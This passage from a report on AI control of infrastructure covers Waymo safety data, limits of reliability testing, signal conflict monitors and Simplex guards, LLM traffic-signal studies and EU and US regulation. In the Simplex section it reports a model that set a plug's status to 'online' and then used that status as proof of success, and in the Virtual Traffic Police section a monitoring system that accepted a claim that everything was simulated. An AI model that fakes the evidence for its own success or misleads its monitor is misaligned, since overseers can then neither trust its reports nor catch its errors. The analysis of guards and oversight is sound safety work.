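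More serious objections concern how far the results apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the miles come from a system that may differ from today's. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for firm conclusions. Both points are correct, so frequent updates make it hard to establish how safe the current version is.

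Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. The figures would also leave out the ambulance delay that stalled Waymo cars caused during the San Francisco blackout.

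Waymo's problems on freeways show that a good record in some conditions can be a poor guide to performance in others. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days after the first incident, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

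Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to make changes, but regulators said its cars kept entering construction zones. The 271 million miles were little help in predicting this problem because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Because the cars share their software, they also share its faults, but one successful update can correct a fault in all of them.

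Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the company acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates.

The record also shows how much the evidence needed depends on the target failure rate. At an average of 25 miles per hour, human drivers in the comparison have about five crashes with a serious injury or death per million hours, and Waymo has about 0.3. That is a large improvement, but Waymo's rate is still nearly 300 times the rate of catastrophic failures that aviation allows. This comparison is rough because serious crashes and catastrophic failures are different events. Companies could gather enough evidence within a few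 years that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, partly because human drivers crash so often.

### Why grids and airspace yield evidence more slowly

A robotaxi company can start with a few cars in one suburb, each with a person behind the wheel. Most mistakes affect only a few people, and each additional car meets different traffic. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about 2 million hours at 25 miles per hour.

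A national grid control room operates for only 8,760 hours a year. By the rule of three, a full year without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once every four months. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years would take 30 failure-free years. The 22 en route centers in the United States would together need nearly 16 failure-free years to show a rate below one per million center-hours. That estimate would be too optimistic because some storms affect several centers at once.

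Grid operators could learn faster how an AI handles common problems by counting events. A generator fails somewhere in North America every day, so an AI that helped respond to each failure could handle 300 within a year. If it made no mistakes, its error rate for ordinary generator failures would probably be below 1 percent. This would reveal very little about how it would handle the rare but most damaging events, in which a chain of failures blacks out several states.

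Operators also cannot easily limit the damage a model might do while they gather evidence. They could try it on one substation or a small island's grid, but success there would not show that it could manage a large network.

### What simulation, shadow trials and prior knowledge can add

Simulation can supply the missing hours. The city would need to simulate 54 billion decisions to match the 300 million signal-hours that SIL 4 requires. If each decision took one second, 10,000 copies of the model could finish in about two months, which would be expensive but conceivable.

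Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that once computers can run enough tests, the main doubts are whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. The traffic signal tests described earlier, for example, left out faulty detectors, and more runs would not have made up for that.

Simulation suits slow planning better than fast control, because a computer can run through years of infrequent decisions in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system making one decision a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, while one making ten decisions a second would need 1.1 million years. They cautioned that each decision usually takes longer to test in slower systems, and that someone still has to check whether the answers are right.

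Engineers can also base simulations on real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare on the road. But the method starts with mistakes that people made, so it would not reveal crashes that only software causes.

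Shadow trials, like those that Project Bluebird planned for air traffic control, test a model in real conditions without putting anyone at risk. The city could run a model alongside its existing signal controllers for four months and check every command the model proposed. Those hours would be almost as informative as live ones about errors visible in a single command, such as a green that is too short. As in air traffic control, they would be much less informative about errors that build up over several decisions.

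Well-founded prior knowledge can also shorten a test. A researcher who worked on a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, that nobody would put a car on the road knowing only how many miles it had driven. The researcher thinks it is better to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, but writes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

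Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has produced a sufficiently safe system in all n of its previous uses, and nobody has any other information, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is about 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Developers of language models cannot yet point to a single model that has met SIL 4 in this kind of work.

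Following a good standard is not enough either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that engineers who used the standard still disagreed about what following it proved.

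The most practical option may be to require lower reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is feasible for many systems. Separate safety devices must then provide the rest of the protection.

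## Independent guards and safe fallbacks

A typical American signal cabinet already contains a guard, which is a simple, independent device or program that blocks unsafe commands whatever the AI proposes. This guard is called a conflict monitor, and newer versions have names such as "malfunction management unit". The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Test Method T 423* (2024) treats the names as synonyms, although the U.S. Access Board describes the newer unit as more advanced because it also communicates with the signal controller.

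### From a wrong command to flashing red

Suppose a language model commands a green light for east-west traffic while north-south traffic still has one, and the controller carries out the command. Electronic switches in the cabinet then power both sets of green lamps.

The monitor checks this power rather than the command. The *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, has the switches measure the voltage on each lamp circuit over two cycles of the mains supply, or a thirtieth of a second, and report it to the monitor. A software fault in the controller cannot hide the second green, because its voltage is still on the wire. The same measurement can reveal faults unrelated to AI, such as the faulty switches and wrong wiring mentioned in the patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*.

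The monitor compares the active circuits with a table of permitted combinations. NCDOT's *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming* shows that North Carolina stores this table on a plug-in card. The monitor's 18 channels make 153 possible pairs, and the card comes with a small electrical link for each one. A pair counts as a conflict until a technician removes its link. For example, the technician removes links 2-5 and 2-6 to let traffic going straight run at the same time as either the left turn from the same approach or the oncoming traffic.

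A technician who forgets to remove a link will soon find out, because the intersection starts flashing when there is no real conflict. Removing the wrong link is worse, because a real conflict can then go undetected. Washington's test would not reveal this mistake, because technicians replace the intersection's own card with a laboratory card that has every link in place before they simulate conflicts.

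A conflict must also last for a minimum time before the monitor responds. The City of Winnipeg sets this limit at 250 milliseconds, compared with 500 in California's specification. Winnipeg's flashing signals are on for only 300 milliseconds at a time, so a monitor with a 500-millisecond limit could miss conflicts involving them. The *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* from EDI, a monitor manufacturer, describes a faulty switch that lights a green for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. Each flash is too short to trigger the normal check, so the monitor adds repeated flashes together.

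The monitor then takes control away from the signal controller and starts the flashing. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* specifies flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. EDI's monitor keeps the signals flashing after such a fault until someone presses its reset button or uses its external reset input. A command from the AI would not end the flashing unless someone had connected the AI to that input.

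So the monitor cuts the second green short, typically within half a second, rather than preventing it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Most drivers waiting at the line would not have moved yet, but one already approaching at speed might enter the junction.

### Errors that would get past it

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes a conventional controller's own limits. If the AI has to work through such a controller, two layers of protection apply to its commands.

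| Error by the AI | Controller's own limits | Comparison of lamps with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Green for crossing traffic | Prevent it | Triggers flashing red |
| Green that is too short | Prevent it | No effect |
| One approach left on red | Prevent it only if the maximum green is in force and a detector registers the waiting traffic | No effect |
| Ambulance held at a red light | Help only if the ambulance can trigger priority | No effect |
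| Dangerous order of left turns | May allow it | No effect |

The last error is easy to overlook because each combination of lights shown is permitted, and the danger comes from their order. Suppose a driver is waiting in the junction to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic. When the driver's light turns yellow, the driver assumes that oncoming traffic also has yellow and will stop. But if the AI has scheduled the opposite left turn last, oncoming traffic may still have green. Traffic engineers call this the "left turn trap". Cities can remove it with a flashing yellow arrow, but an AI that is free to reorder phases might create other dangerous sequences.

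The controller's limits also depend on which of its inputs the AI can use. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* lists one input that skips a phase even when traffic is waiting, one that disables the maximum green, and one that removes the short period when all directions have a red light. Connecting an AI to all three removes much of the protection. It is safer to let the AI choose only among timing plans that engineers have already checked. If its commands stop arriving, the controller can return to its own daily schedule, which disrupts traffic far less than flashing red.

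### The Simplex design

The conflict monitor is a special case of a design called Simplex, also called runtime assurance. A Simplex system has four parts: a capable controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and describes its aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

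*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a system that sorts a list. The system has a fast sorting program that may contain errors and a slow one that is simple enough to verify. It lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the work. The answer is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

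Control is harder, because a monitor often cannot tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the fallback could still cope after the command. In symbols, let x be the present state, u the AI's command, T the time until the next check, and R the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent the harm. The rule is:

carry out u only if every state that x could reach within T under u is in R; otherwise switch to the fallback

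"Could reach" has to include sensor errors and the worst plausible conditions. A mediocre command passes if the fallback can still recover from it.

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 300 centimetres. The open valve raises the level by 2 centimetres a second and takes 10 seconds to close, during which the level rises another 10 centimetres as the flow tapers off. The sensor may be wrong by 3 centimetres, and the guard checks every 5 seconds. The AI may keep the valve open only if:

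measured level + 3 + (2 × 5) + 10 ≤ 300

The guard must therefore start closing the valve once the reading exceeds 277 centimetres. If it checked only once a minute, the level could rise by 120 centimetres between checks instead of 10, and the limit would fall to 167. The slower guard could be just as safe, but the AI could then use little more than half the tank.

According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if faults in the unproven part cannot corrupt the guard or the fallback, the fallback runs in time, and it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The first condition is especially important with AI agents. In the home-energy experiment, a model changed a plug's status to "online" and then treated that status as proof. A guard that relies on a file the AI can edit has the same weakness. Sha's group proposed building the simple controller directly into a programmable chip,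 where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

### Why a guard changes the evidence needed

A guard can make safety much easier to demonstrate. Engineers have to show that the guard, which may be a few hundred lines of fixed logic, almost always catches the language model's dangerous errors, instead of showing that the model almost never makes them.

Suppose, as before, that an AI gives one dangerous command a day. A human supervisor who catches 90 percent of them lets one through every ten days. A guard with the failure rate in the British nuclear guidelines, one in 10,000, lets one through about every 27 years. Testing can demonstrate that failure rate.

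That result assumes that the guard's rule covers every kind of dangerous command. If it covers only 99 in 100 dangerous commands, the AI gives one that the rule misses every 100 days on average, and the guard won't stop it even if its hardware never fails. The dangers a rule leaves out usually matter more than how often the guard's hardware fails.

### Virtual Traffic Police

Two recent designs for traffic signals put a language model above a conventional controller, unlike the systems described earlier, in which the model chooses each green light. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses the model for incidents that normally require a police officer to direct traffic, such as a crash that blocks a road.

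In this design, the model adjusts the controller's estimate of how much traffic each lane can carry. The team tried two controllers, including MaxPressure, the simple rule described earlier. MaxPressure multiplies the pressure from each queue by a weight, the lane's estimated capacity, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. Suppose a blocked lane has a pressure of 20 and an open one has 12. With equal weights, the blocked lane gets a green light that nobody can use. If the model lowers the blocked lane's weight to 0.7 and leaves the open lane's at 1, the blocked lane still gets the green, because its total is 14 against 12. With a weight of 0, the open lane gets it. In one of the team's examples, the model gave blocked lanes a weight of 0.7 with minimal instructions and 0.5 with step-by-step instructions. It chose 0 only when it could also look up similar past incidents in a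 database.

The team simulated an hour of the morning peak at one large intersection, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The database contained six past incidents (three crashes and three cases of road maintenance). A language model also served as a "verifier" that judged each decision, and its comments were added to the database for use in later decisions. The table gives the results for two incidents that were not in the database, with MaxPressure and heavy traffic. Where two figures appear, the first is for DeepSeek-V3.

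| Version | Average ambulance delay, seconds | Elderly pedestrians who finished crossing on green, percent |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 97.6 | 30 |
| Model with minimal instructions | 65.1 / 71.5 | 4 / 16 |
| Full system, first encounter | 5.2 / 71.0 | 84 / 98 |
| Full system, second encounter | 0 / 6.3 | 99 / 99 |

For crashes, the full system cut the average delay from 306 seconds to 232, while the model without the database cut it to 263. The reduction during road maintenance was much smaller, from 140 seconds to 135.

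These are good results, but the comparison favoured the model. The controller's minimum green for these crossings was 30 seconds, enough for someone walking at 1.3 metres per second to cover 39 metres. The simulated elderly pedestrians walked at 0.7 metres per second and covered only 21 metres in that time. A longer fixed minimum might have helped many of them without any AI, though it would have delayed traffic all day. The team did not test a longer minimum or the conventional equipment that gives ambulances priority.

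The 4 percent figure is the most worrying. When DeepSeek-V3 had minimal instructions, far fewer elderly people could finish crossing than with the controller alone, even though the controller still enforced its minimum and maximum green times. A guard that checked only those limits would have approved every signal change.

The verifier is also a weak guard. In the published algorithm, the controller uses the new settings even if the verifier rejects them, although one diagram's caption suggests that only verified settings reach the controller. The verifier is itself a language model, and it reads the same incident report as the model that changes the settings. One of its checks is whether that model changed settings only for the affected lanes, but the same model supplies the list of affected lanes. If the report names the wrong road, both models may agree on the wrong answer, much as Anthropic's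 monitoring system accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

Wei and colleagues conclude that language models can be "trustworthy virtual traffic police officers". That claim is too strong for evidence from one simulated intersection and four kinds of incident. The verifier's comments do seem to help the system improve, but the team leaves a true safety filter to future work.

### A filter before every action

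*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, posted in April 2026, includes such a filter. A small neural network uses the past two minutes of traffic to forecast the next minute, and a program proposes a phase based on the forecast. The language model accepts or adjusts the proposal, but only when queues are growing quickly or the choice is close.

The filter then checks the model's answer against a list of limits: a green of 10 to 45 seconds, the required 3 seconds of yellow, and rules for pedestrians and emergency vehicles. If the answer breaks a limit, the filter picks the nearest permitted action or returns to the original proposal. For example, if a green has lasted 25 seconds and the model's answer would add 30 more, the filter allows 20. If the answer is not in the required format, the system discards it.

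The paper compares this design with fixed timing, a simple queue-based rule, and the forecasting program without a language model. It also reports tests with and without the filter. But it labels all its results as illustrative, to be replaced by real simulation output, so they are not yet evidence of how well the design works.

The design is still useful, because engineers can read and test the list of limits without understanding the language model. Its fallback is weaker than Simplex requires, because the original proposal it falls back on depends on a neural network's forecast. A fixed timing plan would be less efficient but much easier to verify. The filter and the language model also receive the same messages about pedestrians and emergency vehicles, so a broken crossing button would give both wrong information.

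### When the guard shares the AI's sensor

A guard that reads the same sensor as the AI is exposed to the same sensor errors, and so is a human supervisor who relies on that sensor. If the water tank's sensor sticks at 200 centimetres, the guard will keep approving the AI's commands to add water until the tank overflows.

A separate float switch at 285 centimetres, wired directly to the valve, would solve this. The valve would take 10 seconds to close, and the water would stop at 295 centimetres. The switch is cruder than the guard, but its errors have a different cause.

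The conflict monitor has this advantage because it measures the lamps. Protecting pedestrians would be harder, since the guard would need to detect where people are. If it used the AI's camera, it would have the same blind spots. A radar sensor would be better, though heavy rain might still affect the radar and the camera at once.

### What happens when nothing can stop

All-red flashing is a safe state, a condition engineers can put a system into at any time to prevent the main harm. Few other systems have such a convenient safe state. The three cases compare as follows.

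| | Intersection | Aircraft in flight | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can everything stop? | Yes, almost at once | No | Only by causing a blackout |
| Fallback if the AI stops | Flashing red or a fixed timing plan | Instructions that stay safe without follow-up, then human controllers | Governors and conventional software, then human dispatchers |
| Last automatic defence | Conflict monitor | TCAS | Relays that disconnect equipment or customers |
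| Main cost of using it | Queues and confusion | Sudden manoeuvres | Loss of power |

Sha's example of the Boeing 777 shows that a fallback can keep a system running instead of shutting it down. The aircraft's normal flight-control software is complex and efficient. Its backup is a simpler controller based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the simpler controller can handle. If the normal software fails, the simpler controller takes over and the aircraft keeps flying, though less efficiently.

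Air traffic control could apply the same principle by accepting an AI's instruction only if aircraft would stay apart with no further instructions. NATS already teaches its trainees to work this way. But the aircraft would have to stay apart until a human could take over. If a controller needs ten minutes to understand the traffic first, the guard has to check the next ten minutes of flight, in which an airliner at 450 knots covers 75 nautical miles. Keeping every path clear for that distance may be possible over an ocean, but over London it would rule out many efficient instructions. The alternative is to keep a controller who already understands the traffic, which gives up much of the saving from automation.

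TCAS cannot serve as this fallback, because it cannot bring 20 aircraft in to land.

On a power grid, a guard could use a conventional solver to calculate the effect of each switching command before the equipment carries it out. The guard would reject any command that overloads a line or leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of another line. This check suits planned work and restoring power after a failure, when there are minutes to calculate. It works less well in a fast emergency, when several lines may fail before the solver finishes.

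Stopping the AI halfway can also be dangerous. Suppose it has to close one line before opening another, and the guard intervenes after the first step because a reading looks wrong. The half-finished arrangement may be riskier than either the old one or the new one. A guard for such work has to check that the AI can stop safely after each step, not just that the final result is safe.

Guards that each work correctly can still cause harm together. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power onto other lines, whose relays may then disconnect them too. By contrast, when a conflict monitor switches one intersection to flashing red, it does not force the next one to flash.

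The safest response can also change with the situation. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) describes a design for defending computer networks. When the network's control software is badly overloaded, it may be safest to avoid changes that add to its work. When the load is light, a stronger attempt to contain an attack may be acceptable. The design's guard therefore changes the list of permitted actions as conditions change. The guard still follows fixed rules, but it depends on measuring the load correctly.

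### Dangers that are hard to write as a rule

"Never show green to crossing traffic" is a good rule for a guard because it is short and depends on something easy to measure. "Do not delay an ambulance unreasonably" is much harder to check, because the guard would have to locate the ambulance and decide whether clearing its path justifies holding other traffic.

Engineers can often replace such a rule with a cruder one, such as a ban on keeping any approach red for more than three minutes while traffic is waiting. This would stop the worst cases of starvation, but an AI could still keep an ambulance waiting for almost three minutes. A separate priority signal from the ambulance would deal with that case better than a tighter limit.

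A guard that checks one command at a time can also miss dangers that arise from several commands together, such as individually harmless instructions that send three aircraft towards the same point. Predicting further ahead helps, but wind, pilots' reactions and new arrivals make distant predictions less certain. A guard that allows for all this uncertainty may block most of what the AI proposes.

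### The cost of falling back too often

A guard can prevent every collision and still be too disruptive to use. *Introducing a New Approach to Cabinet Fault Visibility at Signalized Intersections*, by Western Systems, a company that sells monitoring equipment, reports that when a signal starts flashing, drivers are unsure what to do, queues build quickly, and staff have to deal with the fault.

Suppose a city has 1,000 signals and an AI causes each one to start flashing once a month, or about 33 a day. If the city has 20 repair crews and each signal takes an hour to fix, it can probably cope. But if a faulty update sets every signal flashing at once, the crews will need 50 hours to visit them all. Ambulances would have to get through the resulting traffic, and extra crashes could offset some of the guard's benefit.

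When a guard intervenes often, managers also come under pressure to loosen its limits. Uber's one-second braking delay reduced the harm from false alarms but also removed protection when the danger was real. A city whose signals fall back to flashing too often would be wiser to restrict the AI, or stop using it, than to lengthen the time a conflict must last before the guard intervenes.

A less drastic first response can reduce the disruption. The filter can reject one bad command and keep the current timing plan. If the AI keeps making errors, the controller can ignore it and use the daily schedule. Flashing red is then necessary only if the lamps show conflicting signals or the controller has failed, so on most days drivers would not notice the AI's mistakes.

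The fallback needs maintenance too. If an AI has set the signal timings for five years, the stored schedule may suit traffic from before a new school or shopping centre opened. The city would have to update the schedule and run it regularly, perhaps for an hour each month, to check that it still works.

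## What laws, regulators and AI providers allow

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, does not forbid a city from using a language model to run its traffic lights. It classes some AI systems as high-risk and sets requirements for those who build or use them, such as testing, documentation and human oversight. American operators mostly work under older rules for their own industries. In both places, the AI company's terms of use may be stricter than the law.

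### Which systems are high-risk in Europe

The EU AI Act classes AI "safety components" in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk, according to the list reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that their failure could endanger lives on a large scale.

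Lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the amendments set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for optimisation, efficiency or automation is exempt unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't exempt a signal-timing model just by describing it as a way to cut delays.

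The European Commission published its interpretation in May, before the final amendments, as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table gives some examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly trigger changes |
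| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor | No example |
| Gas | No example | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of likely outages |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission also exempts a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, which sounds much like the high-risk one. Yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the same draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The Commission exempts outage warnings partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which matter if operators have come to rely on the system.

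Independent safety systems keep the pipeline tool in the gas example out of the high-risk class, but a city would seem to have only a weak case that its conflict monitor does the same for a language model. The Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk and makes no exception for junctions with such a monitor. Accepting the city's argument would also set a bad precedent, because the monitor catches only some of the model's dangerous errors.

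An infrastructure system can also fall outside the rules because of who uses it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, such a system is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. That may suit a law about essential services, but a green light that is too short is just as dangerous in a town without the designation. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

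### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
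- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, human oversight of a high-risk system must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data.

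These requirements cover much of what a supervisor needs, but they don't ensure enough time to act. A stop button might satisfy the last item even if nobody could press it before a collision, unless a court decides that such oversight is not "effective". That item also depends on there being a safe state, which an aircraft in flight does not have. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, since wrong advice apparently misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

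### The new dates

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A private grid company could install an AI system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules indefinitely, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. If the system uses a language model, the exemption could depend on whether replacing the model with a newer version counts as a significant change. It should, because the new version may fail on different inputs.

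The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Companies that follow these standards can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

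### Aviation

The AI Act's infrastructure list does not include air traffic control, and aviation has its own safety regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components under that regulation. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles. Aviation authorities keep their own approval and enforcement procedures, so a company wanting to sell an AI controller would deal with those authorities. EASA's levels of AI are part of the preparation for the Commission's rules.

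### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's approach to AI in aviation, but it is a plan rather than a certification standard. The agency intends to work within existing safety requirements, begin with lower-risk uses and expand as it gains experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with people and organisations.

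The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test learned AI before installing it, whereas learning AI needs continuing checks. A language model is usually fixed between updates, so it counts as learned AI, although frequent updates make the distinction less clear.

NERC's mandatory standards for the power grid require certified operators in the control-room positions that handle real-time reliability. The rule covers staffing, not AI, so it keeps a qualified person in the room without specifying how carefully that person must check a model's advice.

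Nuclear plants have had the strictest staffing rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's traditional rules for power reactors allow only licensed operators to handle the controls and require one to be there whenever the reactor is running. In May 2025 the US president ordered the commission to revise all its regulations. In 2024 the commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, which are advisory.

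The December 2025 guidance against using language models for safety decisions is voluntary too. An American utility would not break any law by ignoring it, although a lawyer for an injured person might cite that as evidence of carelessness.

### What the AI companies permit

The main AI providers' rules differ widely. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 require human review when customers automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure. The policies do not set a standard for the review, so a dispatcher who approves 90 commands an hour might meet the requirement.

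Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from using its models to attack or disrupt infrastructure such as power grids and water plants. It does not address utilities using a model to help run their own equipment. The policy requires human review for certain other uses, such as legal or medical advice to consumers.

As of 2025, Google's cloud terms were the strictest of the three. They prohibited using the service where its failure could be expected to cause death, injury or damage, for example in air traffic control or nuclear facilities. The ban would probably also cover a signal system that relied on the model for safety.

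Downloadable models can also carry restrictions. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure or transportation technologies. The HeraldLight team trained Llama 3.1 to choose green lights, so a city would probably need Meta's permission to use that version on real streets. Models under ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 have no such limits.

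AI providers often revise their terms, so a customer has to check the version in its own contract. A provider that discovers a forbidden use can close the account, and a live intersection run by that provider's AI would suddenly lose its controller.

In Europe these terms also affect who must supply evidence. A customer who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original company must normally hand over documentation, describe the system's known failures and give access for testing. Under the 2026 amendments, it is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not make this change. A customer who ignores such a ban in the terms of use may therefore have full responsibility for the system but little information about it.

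### A city with nobody on duty

Suppose a European city lets a language model set its signal timings from midnight to 5 a.m., when the traffic office is empty. The city is a critical entity, and the high-risk rules already apply.

No EU authority has to approve the system in advance. For infrastructure, the Act lets the provider assess its own system and declare that it complies. The provider then registers the system with the national authorities. The supplier handles these steps if the city bought a finished product, but the city handles them if its own engineers built the system around a general-purpose model. A national regulator can investigate later, and national road law may require further approvals.

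The empty office is a bigger problem. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the city to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An arrangement in which nobody can respond until morning would be hard to defend. The conflict monitor and a stored timing plan do not give anyone the power to intervene, though the city could argue that they are proportionate safeguards built into the system.

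A more defensible arrangement would have an engineer on call who receives alarms and can switch every junction to the stored plan from home. This would probably satisfy the law, though no court has yet ruled on such a case. The engineer could respond to a growing queue or a failed detector, but could not correct a green that was too short for a pedestrian already crossing, so decisions of that kind would remain unsupervised. The city could avoid most of this difficulty by having the model propose a timing plan in the afternoon and an engineer check it before going home.

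The AI Act sets fines for breaches of its own duties, but it does not determine who pays compensation if a pedestrian dies. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a victim's family would have to show that the signal system was defective and caused the death, but not that anyone was negligent. They could sue the system's manufacturer and possibly the company that supplied the model as a component. The city might also be liable under national law for running its roads carelessly, and a driver who ran a red light would share the blame.

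An American city would need no federal approval specifically for the AI. The public agency that runs the signals would remain responsible for them. Whether a victim could sue the agency would depend on state law, since many states protect agencies from claims over certain planning decisions. The AI provider's terms might well be the tightest restriction the city faced.

### Blaming the person in the loop

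Requiring a human to be present can give that person the blame for an accident without making anyone safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe collision, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some blame, but Uber's own decisions had made the lapse more likely.

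An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

European regulators can reply that the Act does not treat oversight as a substitute for a safe system. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company also cannot remove its product from the high-risk class by having a person approve the output. EASA makes the same point in its advice to aviation authorities.

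This is a good answer to the criticism that the law relies on people alone. It is less convincing on blame, because Article 14 sets no minimum response time and no share of errors that supervisors must catch. A company can document a stop button, a training course and a supervisor on the rota without finding out whether that supervisor could have prevented an accident. The Commission could use its promised further guidelines on complying with the high-risk rules to ask companies how many seconds a supervisor has to act and how many planted errors supervisors caught in tests.

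## Whether AI could be trusted with infrastructure control

Passengers already trust fixed automation with their lives, and Google trusts a learned controller with the cooling of its data centres. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for giving a general-purpose language model the same freedom, and legal permission to use one would not provide them. The difference is mostly in what engineers could check before they let each system act alone.

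### Metros and relays

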